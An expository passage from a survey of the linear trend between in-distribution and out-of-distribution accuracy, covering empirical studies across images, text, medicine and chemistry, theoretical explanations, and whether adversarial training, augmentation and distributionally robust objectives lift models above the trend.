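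| Source of new passages | Average drop, models | Drop, humans | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

These slopes and fits are for untransformed scores. For the Amazon reviews, the probit scale raises $R^2$ from 0.89 to 0.94.

The researchers answered the questions themselves and scored 95.1 on the original data, the same as the best model, XLNet. On the Amazon questions, they scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. Bad questions or ambiguous answers therefore cannot account for most of the models' drop, and the questions leave room for a model to score well above the line.

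XLNet is also a warning against reading the trend too precisely. A variant called XLNet-123 scored 94.9 on the original data, almost the same as XLNet, but 85.7 on the Amazon questions, four points higher. Nothing as tight as a one-point band holds here. (The leaderboard includes pretrained models such as BERT and XLNet, so the conjecture about models trained only on ID data would not apply to it anyway.)

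### Recent tests in other fields

For large language models, the closest counterpart relates losses instead of accuracies. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared the loss of over 6,000 model checkpoints on general web text with their loss on the correct answers to test questions. The two losses, $L_x$ and $L_y$, follow

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y,$$

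where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses attainable with the given pretraining data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. After subtraction of those minimum losses, this is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect on the curve. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, changed it only slightly, whereas different pretraining text moved it a long way. This strongly resembles the image results, but there was no matched pair of ID and OOD test sets, and a lower loss need not mean more correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, one group of Mamba models never did better than chance although their losses followed the curve.

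New tests on images give mixed results. For models that learn from ImageNet without using its labels, *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports that accuracy on the standard test set has a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and adversarially selected photographs. The corresponding $R^2$ values, for comparison with those above, are 0.98 and about 0.36. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually increasing image changes, found that larger models had higher OOD accuracy. In one model family, however, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36 with ID accuracy held constant, so the larger models' advantage came from their better ID accuracy.

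In medical imaging, several studies have found the trend or something like it. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) examined methods that reconstruct MRI scans from incomplete measurements, and found a strong correlation between ID and OOD performance under shifts such as from brains to knees. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) found that a line fitted to reconstruction models trained on a single distribution described them well. *An objective comparison of detection and segmentation algorithms for artefacts* reported a correlation of 0.896 between the test scores of 15 teams in a competition to detect image defects in endoscopy and their scores on images from an institute outside the main dataset. For chest X-rays, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) found that five model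 configurations kept largely the same ranking on two outside datasets.

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compared six architectures for classifying brain tumors. Their accuracies were indistinguishable on internal test data but spanned 17 points on external data, and the model with the best validation accuracy did worst on the external data. Six models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy cannot establish or refute a linear trend, but they do show how little such a trend helps a hospital choose among models that all do well on its own test set.

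There is too little data to tell whether the linear trend holds in robotics. *X2Real* (2026) reports ID and OOD scores for four robot control models and *RoboPlayground* (2026) for six, which is too few for a convincing baseline on either benchmark. Models generally performed worse outside the training conditions.

In the most direct recent test, *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained 14 kinds of model with ERM on eight chemistry datasets and created OOD test sets in ten ways. When they held out molecules by scaffold (the core structure of rings and links), the correlation between ID and OOD performance was about 0.9. When they held out whole clusters of chemically similar molecules, it was only about 0.4, and in some cases it was negative.

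The scaffold split was barely a shift. Each scaffold had fewer than two molecules on average, so close relatives of the test molecules often remained in the training data. On a scale where 0 means identical chemical fingerprints and 1 means no overlap, the median distance from a test molecule to its nearest training molecules was 0.61, compared with 0.58 for a random split and 0.71 for the hardest clustering method. In this study, the trend was strong where the test data had hardly changed and weak where they had changed more. But the size of a shift cannot fully explain the difference, because the question-answering models scored 17.4 points lower on average on the Amazon reviews and the line still fitted them well.

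## Why do such different models fall on one line?

Classical theory about distribution shift gives no reason to expect a line. Its results have the form

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D'),$$

where $d$ is a distance between the training distribution $D$ and the shifted distribution $D'$. If that distance is 0.2, a model with 90 percent ID accuracy may have any OOD accuracy from 70 to 100 percent. The linear trend is compatible with such a bound, but so is almost any other pattern. Miller and colleagues therefore looked for a simple setting in which a line follows from the mathematics.

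### A shift in a random direction

Their setting has two equally common classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An input is a list of $d$ numbers from a Gaussian distribution with center $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, and with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the center and the spread to

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma,$$

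where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one. So $\alpha$ rescales the original signal, $\beta$ sets how far the centers move in the random direction, and $\gamma$ rescales the noise.

A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, which is correct whenever $y\,\theta \cdot x$ is positive. On ID data this quantity is Gaussian with mean $\theta\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$, so

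$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right).$$

The probit of the accuracy is the fraction inside the brackets. Putting $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

Without the last term, this is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Suppose the slope is 0.7. An ID accuracy of 95 percent has a probit of 1.645, and $0.7 \times 1.645 = 1.151$ is the probit of an OOD accuracy of about 87.5 percent. For 90 percent ID accuracy, the line gives an OOD accuracy of about 81.5 percent.

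The last term depends on the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\Delta$. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, and the typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance from the line is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

Miller and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 dimensions, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, $\sigma \approx 0.032$ and a $\mu$ of length one. The shift turns the class centers by about 36 degrees, yet the typical distance from the line is only 0.05 on the probit scale, or about one percentage point of OOD accuracy for the classifier with 95 percent ID accuracy. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical distance would be 0.5, and the same classifier could easily have an OOD accuracy of 74 or 95 percent. Nearest neighbors and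 random forests also followed the line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

### Why the training loss drops out

The proof requires only that $\theta$ be independent of $\Delta$, which is true for any procedure that turns samples from the training distribution into a linear classifier. Such procedures include ERM, CVaR DRO, DRO with a chi-squared ball, and adversarial training. They also include group DRO if the group labels come with the training samples and reveal nothing about the shift. Training with a robust objective may produce very different weights from ERM, but in this setting it can only move the classifier along the line, apart from the small random term.

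The result also holds for many classifiers at once, because the bound on their distance from the line grows slowly with their number. In the simulated setting, a single classifier lies within 0.14 of the line on the probit scale with 95 percent probability. With the same probability, a thousand classifiers all lie within 0.23 of it.

A classifier could rise well above the line with a little information about $\Delta$. If the weights of the classifier with 95 percent ID accuracy had a cosine of just 0.05 with $\Delta$, it would score 97.4 percent on OOD data instead of 87.5. A DRO method can't get such information from the training sample alone, but a person who knows what is likely to change might supply it by choosing the ambiguity set.

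### Shifts that break the line

Miller and colleagues describe three changes to the setting that break the line. One is to let an adversary pick the shift after seeing the classifier. In their simulation, the adversary replaced $\Delta$ with a vector of length 0.03, 3 percent as long as the random one, pointing directly against one classifier's weights. By the formula above, this shift would lower a classifier's accuracy from 95 percent ID to about 75 percent.

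The same thing can happen without an adversary. If the new data swap the backgrounds that went with each class in training, a feature that many models have learned to use becomes misleading. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises.

Pretraining data can also provide information about the shift $\Delta$. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues kept the training objective the same but added 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. This raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, and for each amount of extra data, the models fell roughly on a separate line.

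The remaining change concerns the covariance, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction and how they vary together. If the ID covariance is $\Sigma$ and the shift adds equal noise of variance $s^2$ in every direction, the ratio of the ID probit to the OOD probit is

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{s^2\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}.$$

This ratio is the same for every classifier only if $\Sigma$ has equal variance in all directions. In their simulation, 490 coordinates had a variance of 0.5 and ten had a variance of 0.005, and the shift added 0.125 to each. A classifier that uses only the ten low-variance coordinates has 26 times as much noise variance after the shift, while one that uses only the other 490 has 1.25 times as much. If both start at 90 percent ID accuracy, the shift lowers their accuracy to about 60 and 87 percent, respectively.

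To test this on real images, Miller and colleagues evaluated the same CIFAR-10 models on images with two kinds of added noise of similar strength. A line fitted the results poorly for isotropic noise, which is equally strong in all directions ($R^2 = 0.44$), and much better for noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images ($R^2 = 0.93$). The theory predicts this difference, because matched noise multiplies the whole covariance by one number and so divides every probit by the same amount. The result is good evidence that covariance affects the trend, although the fit for matched noise is still looser than for fog and the rebuilt test sets, where $R^2$ was at least 0.99.

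In the covariance example, a training method can gain effective robustness without any data from the shifted distribution. Ridge regularization, which penalizes large weights, did so in the simulation because it discouraged classifiers from relying on the quiet coordinates. Adversarial training should have a similar effect on a linear classifier, since the worst input change of length $\epsilon$ lowers $y\,\theta\cdot x$ by $\epsilon\|\theta\|$. The independence argument therefore doesn't rule out gains from a robust objective whose ambiguity set suits the shift.

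Images are not Gaussian and neural networks are not linear, but a network's last layer is a linear classifier on the features computed by earlier layers. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, checked the theorem's conditions on these features. They compared CIFAR-10 networks before and after test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using unlabeled test images. Under isotropic noise, the average cosine similarity between ID and OOD features was 0.69 for the class means and 0.75 for the covariances before adaptation. The simplest adaptation method raised these to 0.99 and 0.97. ID and OOD accuracy were only weakly related before adaptation, but afterward they followed a line with a slope of 0.758, compared with the 0.751 that the theorem predicts from the changes in the scale of the features.

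The agreement is impressive, but the predicted slope had a standard deviation of 0.075 across architectures. The theorem applies to each network's features separately and does not explain why different networks share one slope.

### Models that get the same images right

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) offers an explanation that makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It starts from the observation that image classifiers tend to succeed and fail on the same images.

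Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent, and each model correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do. Then all three are right on 60 percent of the ID images, only the better two on another 10 percent, and only the best on another 10 percent. If these three groups make up 55, 8 and 8 percent of the shifted data, the OOD accuracies are 55, 63 and 71 percent, and the models lie exactly on a line. If the groups make up 55, 8 and 12 percent, the OOD accuracies are 55, 63 and 75 percent, and the middle model falls two points below the line between the other two. The trend is therefore close to linear as long as the shift changes the sizes of the last two groups by similar factors.

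Mania and Sra turn this into two conditions. A weaker model must rarely be right where a stronger one is wrong, and the shift must not greatly change the probability of any pattern of successes and failures among three models, leaving aside the cases where all succeed or all fail. They checked both on 66 ImageNet models:

- If models with accuracies of 60 and 80 percent made errors independently, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 12 percent of images. The actual figure was below 9 percent for every pair of models and below 5 percent for 76 percent of pairs.
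- Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the probability of each pattern stayed between 0.69 and 1.38 times its original value, with an allowance of less than one percentage point.

Neither condition is enough by itself. Under a large shift, the accuracies of three perfectly ordered models could go from 60, 70 and 80 percent to 50, 90 and 90 percent, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two. Even under a shift as mild as the one to ImageNet-V2, if three models err independently, the middle one could be 16 points off the line.

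The guarantee is looser than the trend it is meant to explain. For models with accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent and at most 5 percent of disagreements in the weaker model's favor, it puts all three within 4.2 points of some line. The actual probit fit was off by at most one point across all 66 models. Mania and Sra suggest that the probit may fit well because the models happen to lie near the limits their theory allows. They also found that two joined straight lines in ordinary percentages fit almost equally well. For CIFAR-10, the second condition holds only if some probabilities can grow by a factor of 2.7. This makes the guarantee poor, although the measured trend is just as tight.

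An earlier model by Recht and colleagues makes the ordering of images explicit by giving every image a hardness and every classifier a single level of skill. Suppose a classifier with skill $s$ is right on an image of hardness $h$ with probability $\Phi(s-h)$, and hardness is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Its accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-m}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right).$$

Since a shift changes only $m$ and $v$, the ID and OOD probits are both linear in $s$, and all classifiers fall on one line. Unlike the line in the Gaussian theorem, this one can have a nonzero offset, as the trends in real data do. But Miller and colleagues point out that it is unclear what hardness corresponds to in actual images.

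By this reasoning, a DRO model can leave the line only by getting different images right, for instance images that are much more common in the shifted data. Mania and Sra guess that CLIP does this, but they do not know whether other models are so similar because of the training data, the kinds of model or something else. If the training data is the cause, an objective that only reweights the same examples may do little to change which images a model gets right.

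### Later theory

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, studied linear models with ridge regularization as the number of training examples and the dimension grow together. Their data are again Gaussian, but the shift changes the covariance. If the shifted data contain no directions that were absent from training, the ID and OOD error rates $R$ satisfy

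$$\ln\tan(\pi R_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \ln\tan(\pi R_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln k.$$

The number $k$ is above 1 when the shift gives more weight to features the model learned poorly. At $k = 5$, an ID error of 5 percent becomes 10.8 percent, and 10 percent becomes 20 percent. The transform is close to a rescaled probit of twice the error rate, so it resembles the empirical trend but doesn't match it exactly.

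This relation holds for a wide range of convex training losses, and for any sample size or amount of label noise. It holds for error rates but fails when performance is measured by logistic or hinge loss. LeJeune and colleagues do not discuss DRO, but their result probably extends to CVaR. By a standard identity, minimizing CVaR amounts to minimizing the average of $\max(\ell - \eta, 0)$, where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\eta$ is a suitable threshold. With $\eta$ fixed, this is ordinary training with another convex loss. The best $\eta$ depends on the training data, so a full proof would need another step.

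The theory predicts a separate curve for each set of features, and different networks did follow different curves when LeJeune and colleagues trained them on one dataset of handwritten digits and tested them on another. The theory is better at explaining why the training loss matters so little than why neural networks and random forests share a line on CIFAR-10.

For regression, *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) proves an exact linear relation between ID and OOD squared error as model size varies, provided the model is unregularized and has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. Theory gives less support for the related pattern in how often models agree. In a similar setting, *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) finds that the line for disagreement can have a different intercept from the line for error, so agreement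 rates may not show the accuracy trend.

Other work explains why the trend can curve or slope downward. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets with a large and a small subpopulation. When the label was unrelated to the subpopulation, accuracies on the two subpopulations followed a line after the probit transform. When a feature such as the background was linked to the label in training, the accuracies followed a curve even after the transform, and a stronger link made the curve more pronounced. Models trained with group DRO, which they tried on one dataset, showed the same kind of curve. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can turn negative when models memorize wrong labels and the data contain many irrelevant features.

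The choice of models and test data may also contribute to the trend. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed negative correlations because they sampled too narrow a range of models. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a positive trend can result from averaging over very different OOD examples. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a test reliably reveals dependence on spurious correlations, and shows that a strong positive trend should not appear when those conditions hold. If this is right, a tight line on a benchmark is a sign that the benchmark cannot show the benefit of a method designed to remove that dependence.

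## Do adversarial training and data augmentation beat the trend?

Adversarial training and data augmentation hardly move ImageNet classifiers off the baseline trend on newly collected photographs, but they can lift a model well above it on paintings and sketches. Much of the evidence comes from Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Eighty-six of the models had an explicit robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or a modified architecture. None used group DRO or a divergence ball, because the team knew of no such models for ImageNet.

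### Two ways to alter the training images

Adversarial training is DRO with an ambiguity set of slightly altered images. To search for the worst alteration of each training image, the algorithm calculates how the loss depends on every pixel, shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this a few times. It then updates the model to lower the loss on the altered image. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, used three such steps and a limit of $\epsilon = 4/255$, so no color value could change by more than 4 on the usual 0–255 scale.

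Data augmentation also trains on altered images, but it usually picks the alterations at random and so minimizes an average loss. AugMix combines simple operations, such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colors. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which passes each image through a network built to compress or sharpen pictures. Randomly changing that network's weights and signals distorts the image but leaves it recognizable.

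### Three kinds of natural shift

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and they used three kinds. Dataset shifts, which come from collecting images in a different way, include ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and single "anchor" frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Consistency shifts also use the frames around each anchor. ID accuracy is measured on the anchor frames alone, while OOD accuracy counts an anchor as correct only if the model classifies it and all of its similar neighbors (up to 20) correctly. Adversarially filtered shifts use images selected because a model gets them wrong. For ImageNet-A, that model was a ResNet-50.

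Of the three types of shift, consistency shifts most resemble the problem adversarial training addresses, because the frames look alike to a person and the score depends on the frame the model classifies worst.

### New photographs

The results on ImageNet-V2 for variants of one network, ResNet-50, are typical of the dataset shifts.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2 |
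|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | −0.77 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | +0.73 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | −0.08 |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 4/255$ | 62.4 | +0.53 |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 47.9 | +1.35 |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret, because repeating ordinary training can change $\rho$ by about a point. Four ordinarily trained ResNet-50s in the collection, all with an ID accuracy of about 76 percent, have $\rho$ values from −0.77 to +0.31. Training on the worst of ten random rotations of each image, another worst-case objective, also made little difference. Two ResNet-18s trained this way have $\rho$ values of 0.72 and −0.05, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary ResNet-18.

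The largest $\rho$ in the table belongs to a model that lost 28 points of ID accuracy, but replacing some of the ordinary ResNet-50's answers with random guesses would produce a larger one. If enough answers were replaced to lower its ID accuracy to 47.9 percent, its $\rho$ would be nearly 4 points, by a rough calculation that uses a logit line through AlexNet and ResNet-152. At 62.4 percent, it would be about 2.5 points. Both adversarially trained models have a smaller $\rho$ than the ResNet-50 with guesses would have at the same ID accuracy, so their small positive values are not evidence of robustness to this shift.

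There were exceptions on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust. A ResNet-50 trained on images with heavy JPEG compression had a $\rho$ of 5.4 and a $\tau$ of 6.3, and training on four other kinds of corruption also made both measures positive. The JPEG result might be explained by the fact that video frames are compressed too, but nobody tested this. YTBB-Robust also has only 2,530 images and the loosest baseline of the four dataset shifts. On ImageNet-V2, the JPEG-trained model has a $\rho$ of −0.21. On ImageNet-A, the interventions had little effect once the baseline allowed for the bend at ResNet-50's accuracy.

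### Neighboring video frames

Adversarial training produces effective robustness on the consistency shifts. Across all adversarially trained models, $\rho$ averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues calculated $\tau$ only for the ResNet-50 variants, which share a parent. These variants averaged a $\rho$ of 4.3 and a $\tau$ of −8.5 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, as given earlier, and 3.9 and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

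If the parent was on the line, the loss of ID accuracy lowered the expected OOD accuracy by about 12.8 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and adversarial training recovered only 4.3 of those points. The ordinary ResNet-50 is therefore still the better choice for a user who cares about the worst frame. On YTBB-Robust, the loss and the recovery nearly cancel, and a few adversarially trained models have a positive $\tau$.

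The worst-case guarantee does not cover these tests, even though they resemble its ambiguity set, because a slight camera movement can change the pixels along every edge by far more than 4/255.

### Robustness to attacks and corruptions

Adversarial training works very well against the attacks it simulates. Averaged over four mild attacks, the adversarially trained version with $\epsilon = 4/255$ classified about 60 percent of images correctly, compared with 21 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50. Miller and colleagues note that accuracy under such attacks does not follow a linear trend, because ordinary models usually have little or no robustness to them, while several special training methods provide some.

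Data augmentation similarly helps on artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has an effective robustness $\rho$ of 14.2 points on these corruptions, but −0.08 on ImageNet-V2. Across all the non-standard models, $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with accuracy on corrupted images, which therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in $\rho$. Its correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks was −0.05.

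The correlations are much higher when the artificial and natural changes are similar. Robustness to attacks had a correlation of 0.84 with effective robustness on neighboring frames in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.70 in YTBB-Robust. But training against an artificial change may not improve robustness to natural ones. One model trained on images with altered color saturation lost 1 percent of its accuracy under that change, while a baseline model lost 12 percent. On neighboring video frames, the trained model lost 18 percent and the baseline lost 19 percent.

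Results on blurry photographs are more encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and DeepAugment with AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error on them from 58.7 to 51.7 percent, with almost no change in ordinary ImageNet error. Because there are so few photographs, each of those two percentages has a margin of error of about three points. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same comparison had a much higher error, 71.6 percent.

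### Paintings, cartoons and sketches

The clearest exceptions to the trend come from ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues built it from 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators, by contrast, were told to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc."

Taori and colleagues added this test to their study. DeepAugment with AugMix reached a $\rho$ of 11.2 points on ResNeXt-101, a large network, and 10.2 on a ResNet-50. For the ResNet-50, error on ImageNet-R fell from 63.9 to 53.2 percent, so $\tau$ is +10.7, while ID error on the same 200 classes barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.0 percent. This is the best evidence in either study that an intervention without extra data can produce effective robustness on natural images.

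One adversarially trained network, with added layers that smooth its internal features, had a $\rho$ of 22.7 and a $\tau$ of 5.7. The positive $\tau$ shows that this gain is real, although much of the 22.7 points only offsets lost ID accuracy. AdvProp, which trains on ordinary and adversarial images together, had a smaller $\rho$ of 7.5 but the highest ImageNet-R accuracy of any model without extra data, at 57.8 percent. (Some models trained on extra data did better still.)

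Not every form of adversarial training helps. The version that Hendrycks and colleagues tested raised ImageNet-R error from 63.9 to 68.6 percent. The model was also a poor classifier on ImageNet, where its accuracy was 53.8 percent.

### Why renditions differ from rebuilt test sets

ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur. Texture is as useful on ImageNet-V2 as on the original test set, so a network that stops using it loses accuracy on both. A line drawing preserves an animal's outline without its fur, so a network that has learned to use shape can recognize animals that an ordinary network misses. In terms of the Gaussian model, this shift changes one particular feature instead of acting in a random direction, and both interventions make the network depend less on that feature.

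Researchers measure how much a model relies on shape by showing it images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counting how often it answers by shape. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 adversarially trained models with their ordinary counterparts and found that the share of shape-based answers rose from 29 to 72 percent. Liu and colleagues blurred images and found that adversarially trained models needed less fine detail than ordinary models to answer correctly.

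If texture explains why augmentation helps, augmentation should help little where texture is not the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on North American storefronts and tested them on French ones. Error for an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 27.2 percent to 56.7 percent on the French images. On those same images, error was 55.4 percent with AugMix and 59.1 percent with DeepAugment. On photographs of clothing that varied in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much was hidden, ID performance explained nearly all the differences between methods.

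Hendrycks and colleagues are right that their ImageNet-R results refute the general claim that robustness interventions cannot help with natural shifts. But their storefront and clothing results agree with what Taori and colleagues found on new photographs, and they too conclude that no method helps consistently.

Results also differ between types of rendition. When *CNS-Bench* gradually increased the strength of a style, the model ranking stayed the same for cartoons but changed considerably for paintings.

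### Newer architectures

Most of the adversarially trained models in the 2020 study were ResNets or close relatives. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer designs, including ConvNeXt, a modernized convolutional network, and vision transformers such as ViT and Swin.

| Model | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Ordinary | 83.8 | 73.7 | 26.3 | 51.3 | 38.2 |
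| ConvNeXt-B | Adversarial | 77.1 | 64.9 | 16.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 83.4 | 72.3 | 25.5 | 46.6 | 32.4 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.8 | 64.5 | 15.5 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| ViT-B | Ordinary | 75.8 | 61.6 | 13.2 | 32.8 | 23.7 |
| ViT-B | Adversarial | 73.4 | 60.4 | 12.7 | 50.7 | 35.7 |
| ResNet-101 | Ordinary | 77.3 | 65.7 | 19.1 | 38.7 | 26.4 |

The pattern holds in their results, which allow 14 such comparisons within one architecture. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet in all 14, but raised it on ImageNet-R in 13 and on sketches in eight.

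Liu and colleagues did not fit a baseline, but the ordinary ResNet-101 can stand in for one because its ID accuracy is nearly the same as the adversarially trained Swin-B's. The Swin-B scores 1.2 points lower than the ResNet-101 on ImageNet-V2, about what its slightly lower ID accuracy would predict, 3.6 points lower on ObjectNet, and 14.8 points higher on ImageNet-R. Adversarial training seems to put a model on the trend for rebuilt test sets, below it for household objects in unusual positions, and far above it for renditions.

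ViT-B gained the most on renditions and lost the least elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial images act as data augmentation for an architecture with few built-in assumptions about images. The ordinary ViT-B was also a weak baseline, since the same architecture reaches 83.6 percent on ImageNet after self-supervised pretraining.

Results were less favorable for the 11 pairs in the study by Hesse and colleagues. The study's OOD score is accuracy on renditions, sketches, stylized images, edges and silhouettes, divided by ID accuracy. Adversarial training raised this ratio only from 0.60 to 0.63, which was not statistically significant, and lowered ID accuracy from 82 to 74 percent. Multiplying the averages suggests that OOD accuracy itself fell slightly, from about 49 to 47 percent. So a large increase in the use of shape does not guarantee more correct answers, even on images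 without normal texture.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that, with ImageNet-pretrained weights, some augmentation methods beat much larger models, but only when the training data contained no misleading link between the label and another feature.

Another approach still trains against the worst case, but over realistic changes instead of small pixel changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes using a generative model to learn these changes from examples, and reports accuracy up to 20 to 30 points higher than that of adversarially trained classifiers under challenging natural conditions. This is a weak comparison, because ordinary training also beats adversarial training on many natural shifts. The examples also give the method information about the shift that the original training set may lack.

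## Do distributionally robust objectives lift models above the trend?

The available comparisons do not show that DRO raises models above the baseline trend on data from new cameras, hospitals or states. DRO does improve accuracy on groups in the training data for which models otherwise have low accuracy, sometimes by more than ten points. The evidence is limited despite the many papers on DRO, because several comparisons with ERM report only OOD accuracy, without the in-distribution accuracy needed to compare a model with the trend.

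### Which studies tested DRO

Miller and colleagues wrote that DRO does not improve on ERM baselines, citing three studies. One of these, the ImageNet study by Taori and colleagues, supports the claim only for adversarial training, because it included no models trained with group DRO or with DRO over a divergence ball. Nobody seems to have added such a model to an ImageNet plot of ID and OOD accuracy since then.

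The other two studies did test group DRO. DomainBed, which Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published in 2020, is a collection of image benchmarks that compares methods by their accuracy on a domain left out of training, such as cartoons. With the remaining domains as its groups, group DRO did no better than ERM. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues ran group DRO on all ten datasets.

Later studies tested more objectives. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports results for CVaR and group DRO on three WILDS datasets. Gardner and colleagues compared three DRO objectives on tabular data, and so did Liu, Wang and colleagues in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023).

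| Study | DRO objectives | Data | ID and OOD accuracy both reported for DRO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Adversarial training only | ImageNet | Yes |
| DomainBed | Group | Images | No, OOD only |
| Koh and colleagues | Group | Images, text, molecules, code | On some datasets |
| *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* | CVaR, group | Images, text | On some datasets, as average and worst-group accuracy |
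| Gardner and colleagues | Chi-squared, CVaR, group | 15 tabular tasks | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Chi-squared, CVaR, group | 5 tabular datasets | Yes |

With the ERM model as the parent, OOD accuracy alone is enough to compute $\tau$ but not $\rho$. It can therefore show that an intervention is not useful, but it cannot show where the model lies relative to the line.

### New cameras, hospitals and molecules

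Group DRO scored lower than ERM on nine of the ten WILDS datasets. Each dataset has its own metric, and higher is always better.

| Dataset | Shifted data | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | New cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Cell images from new laboratory batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecules with new scaffolds | 27.2 | 22.4 |
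| GlobalWheat | Wheat fields at new places and times | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years, worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | New countries, worse of urban and rural areas | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | New reviewers, tenth percentile | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | Code from new repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments | Worst demographic group | 56.0 | 70.0 |

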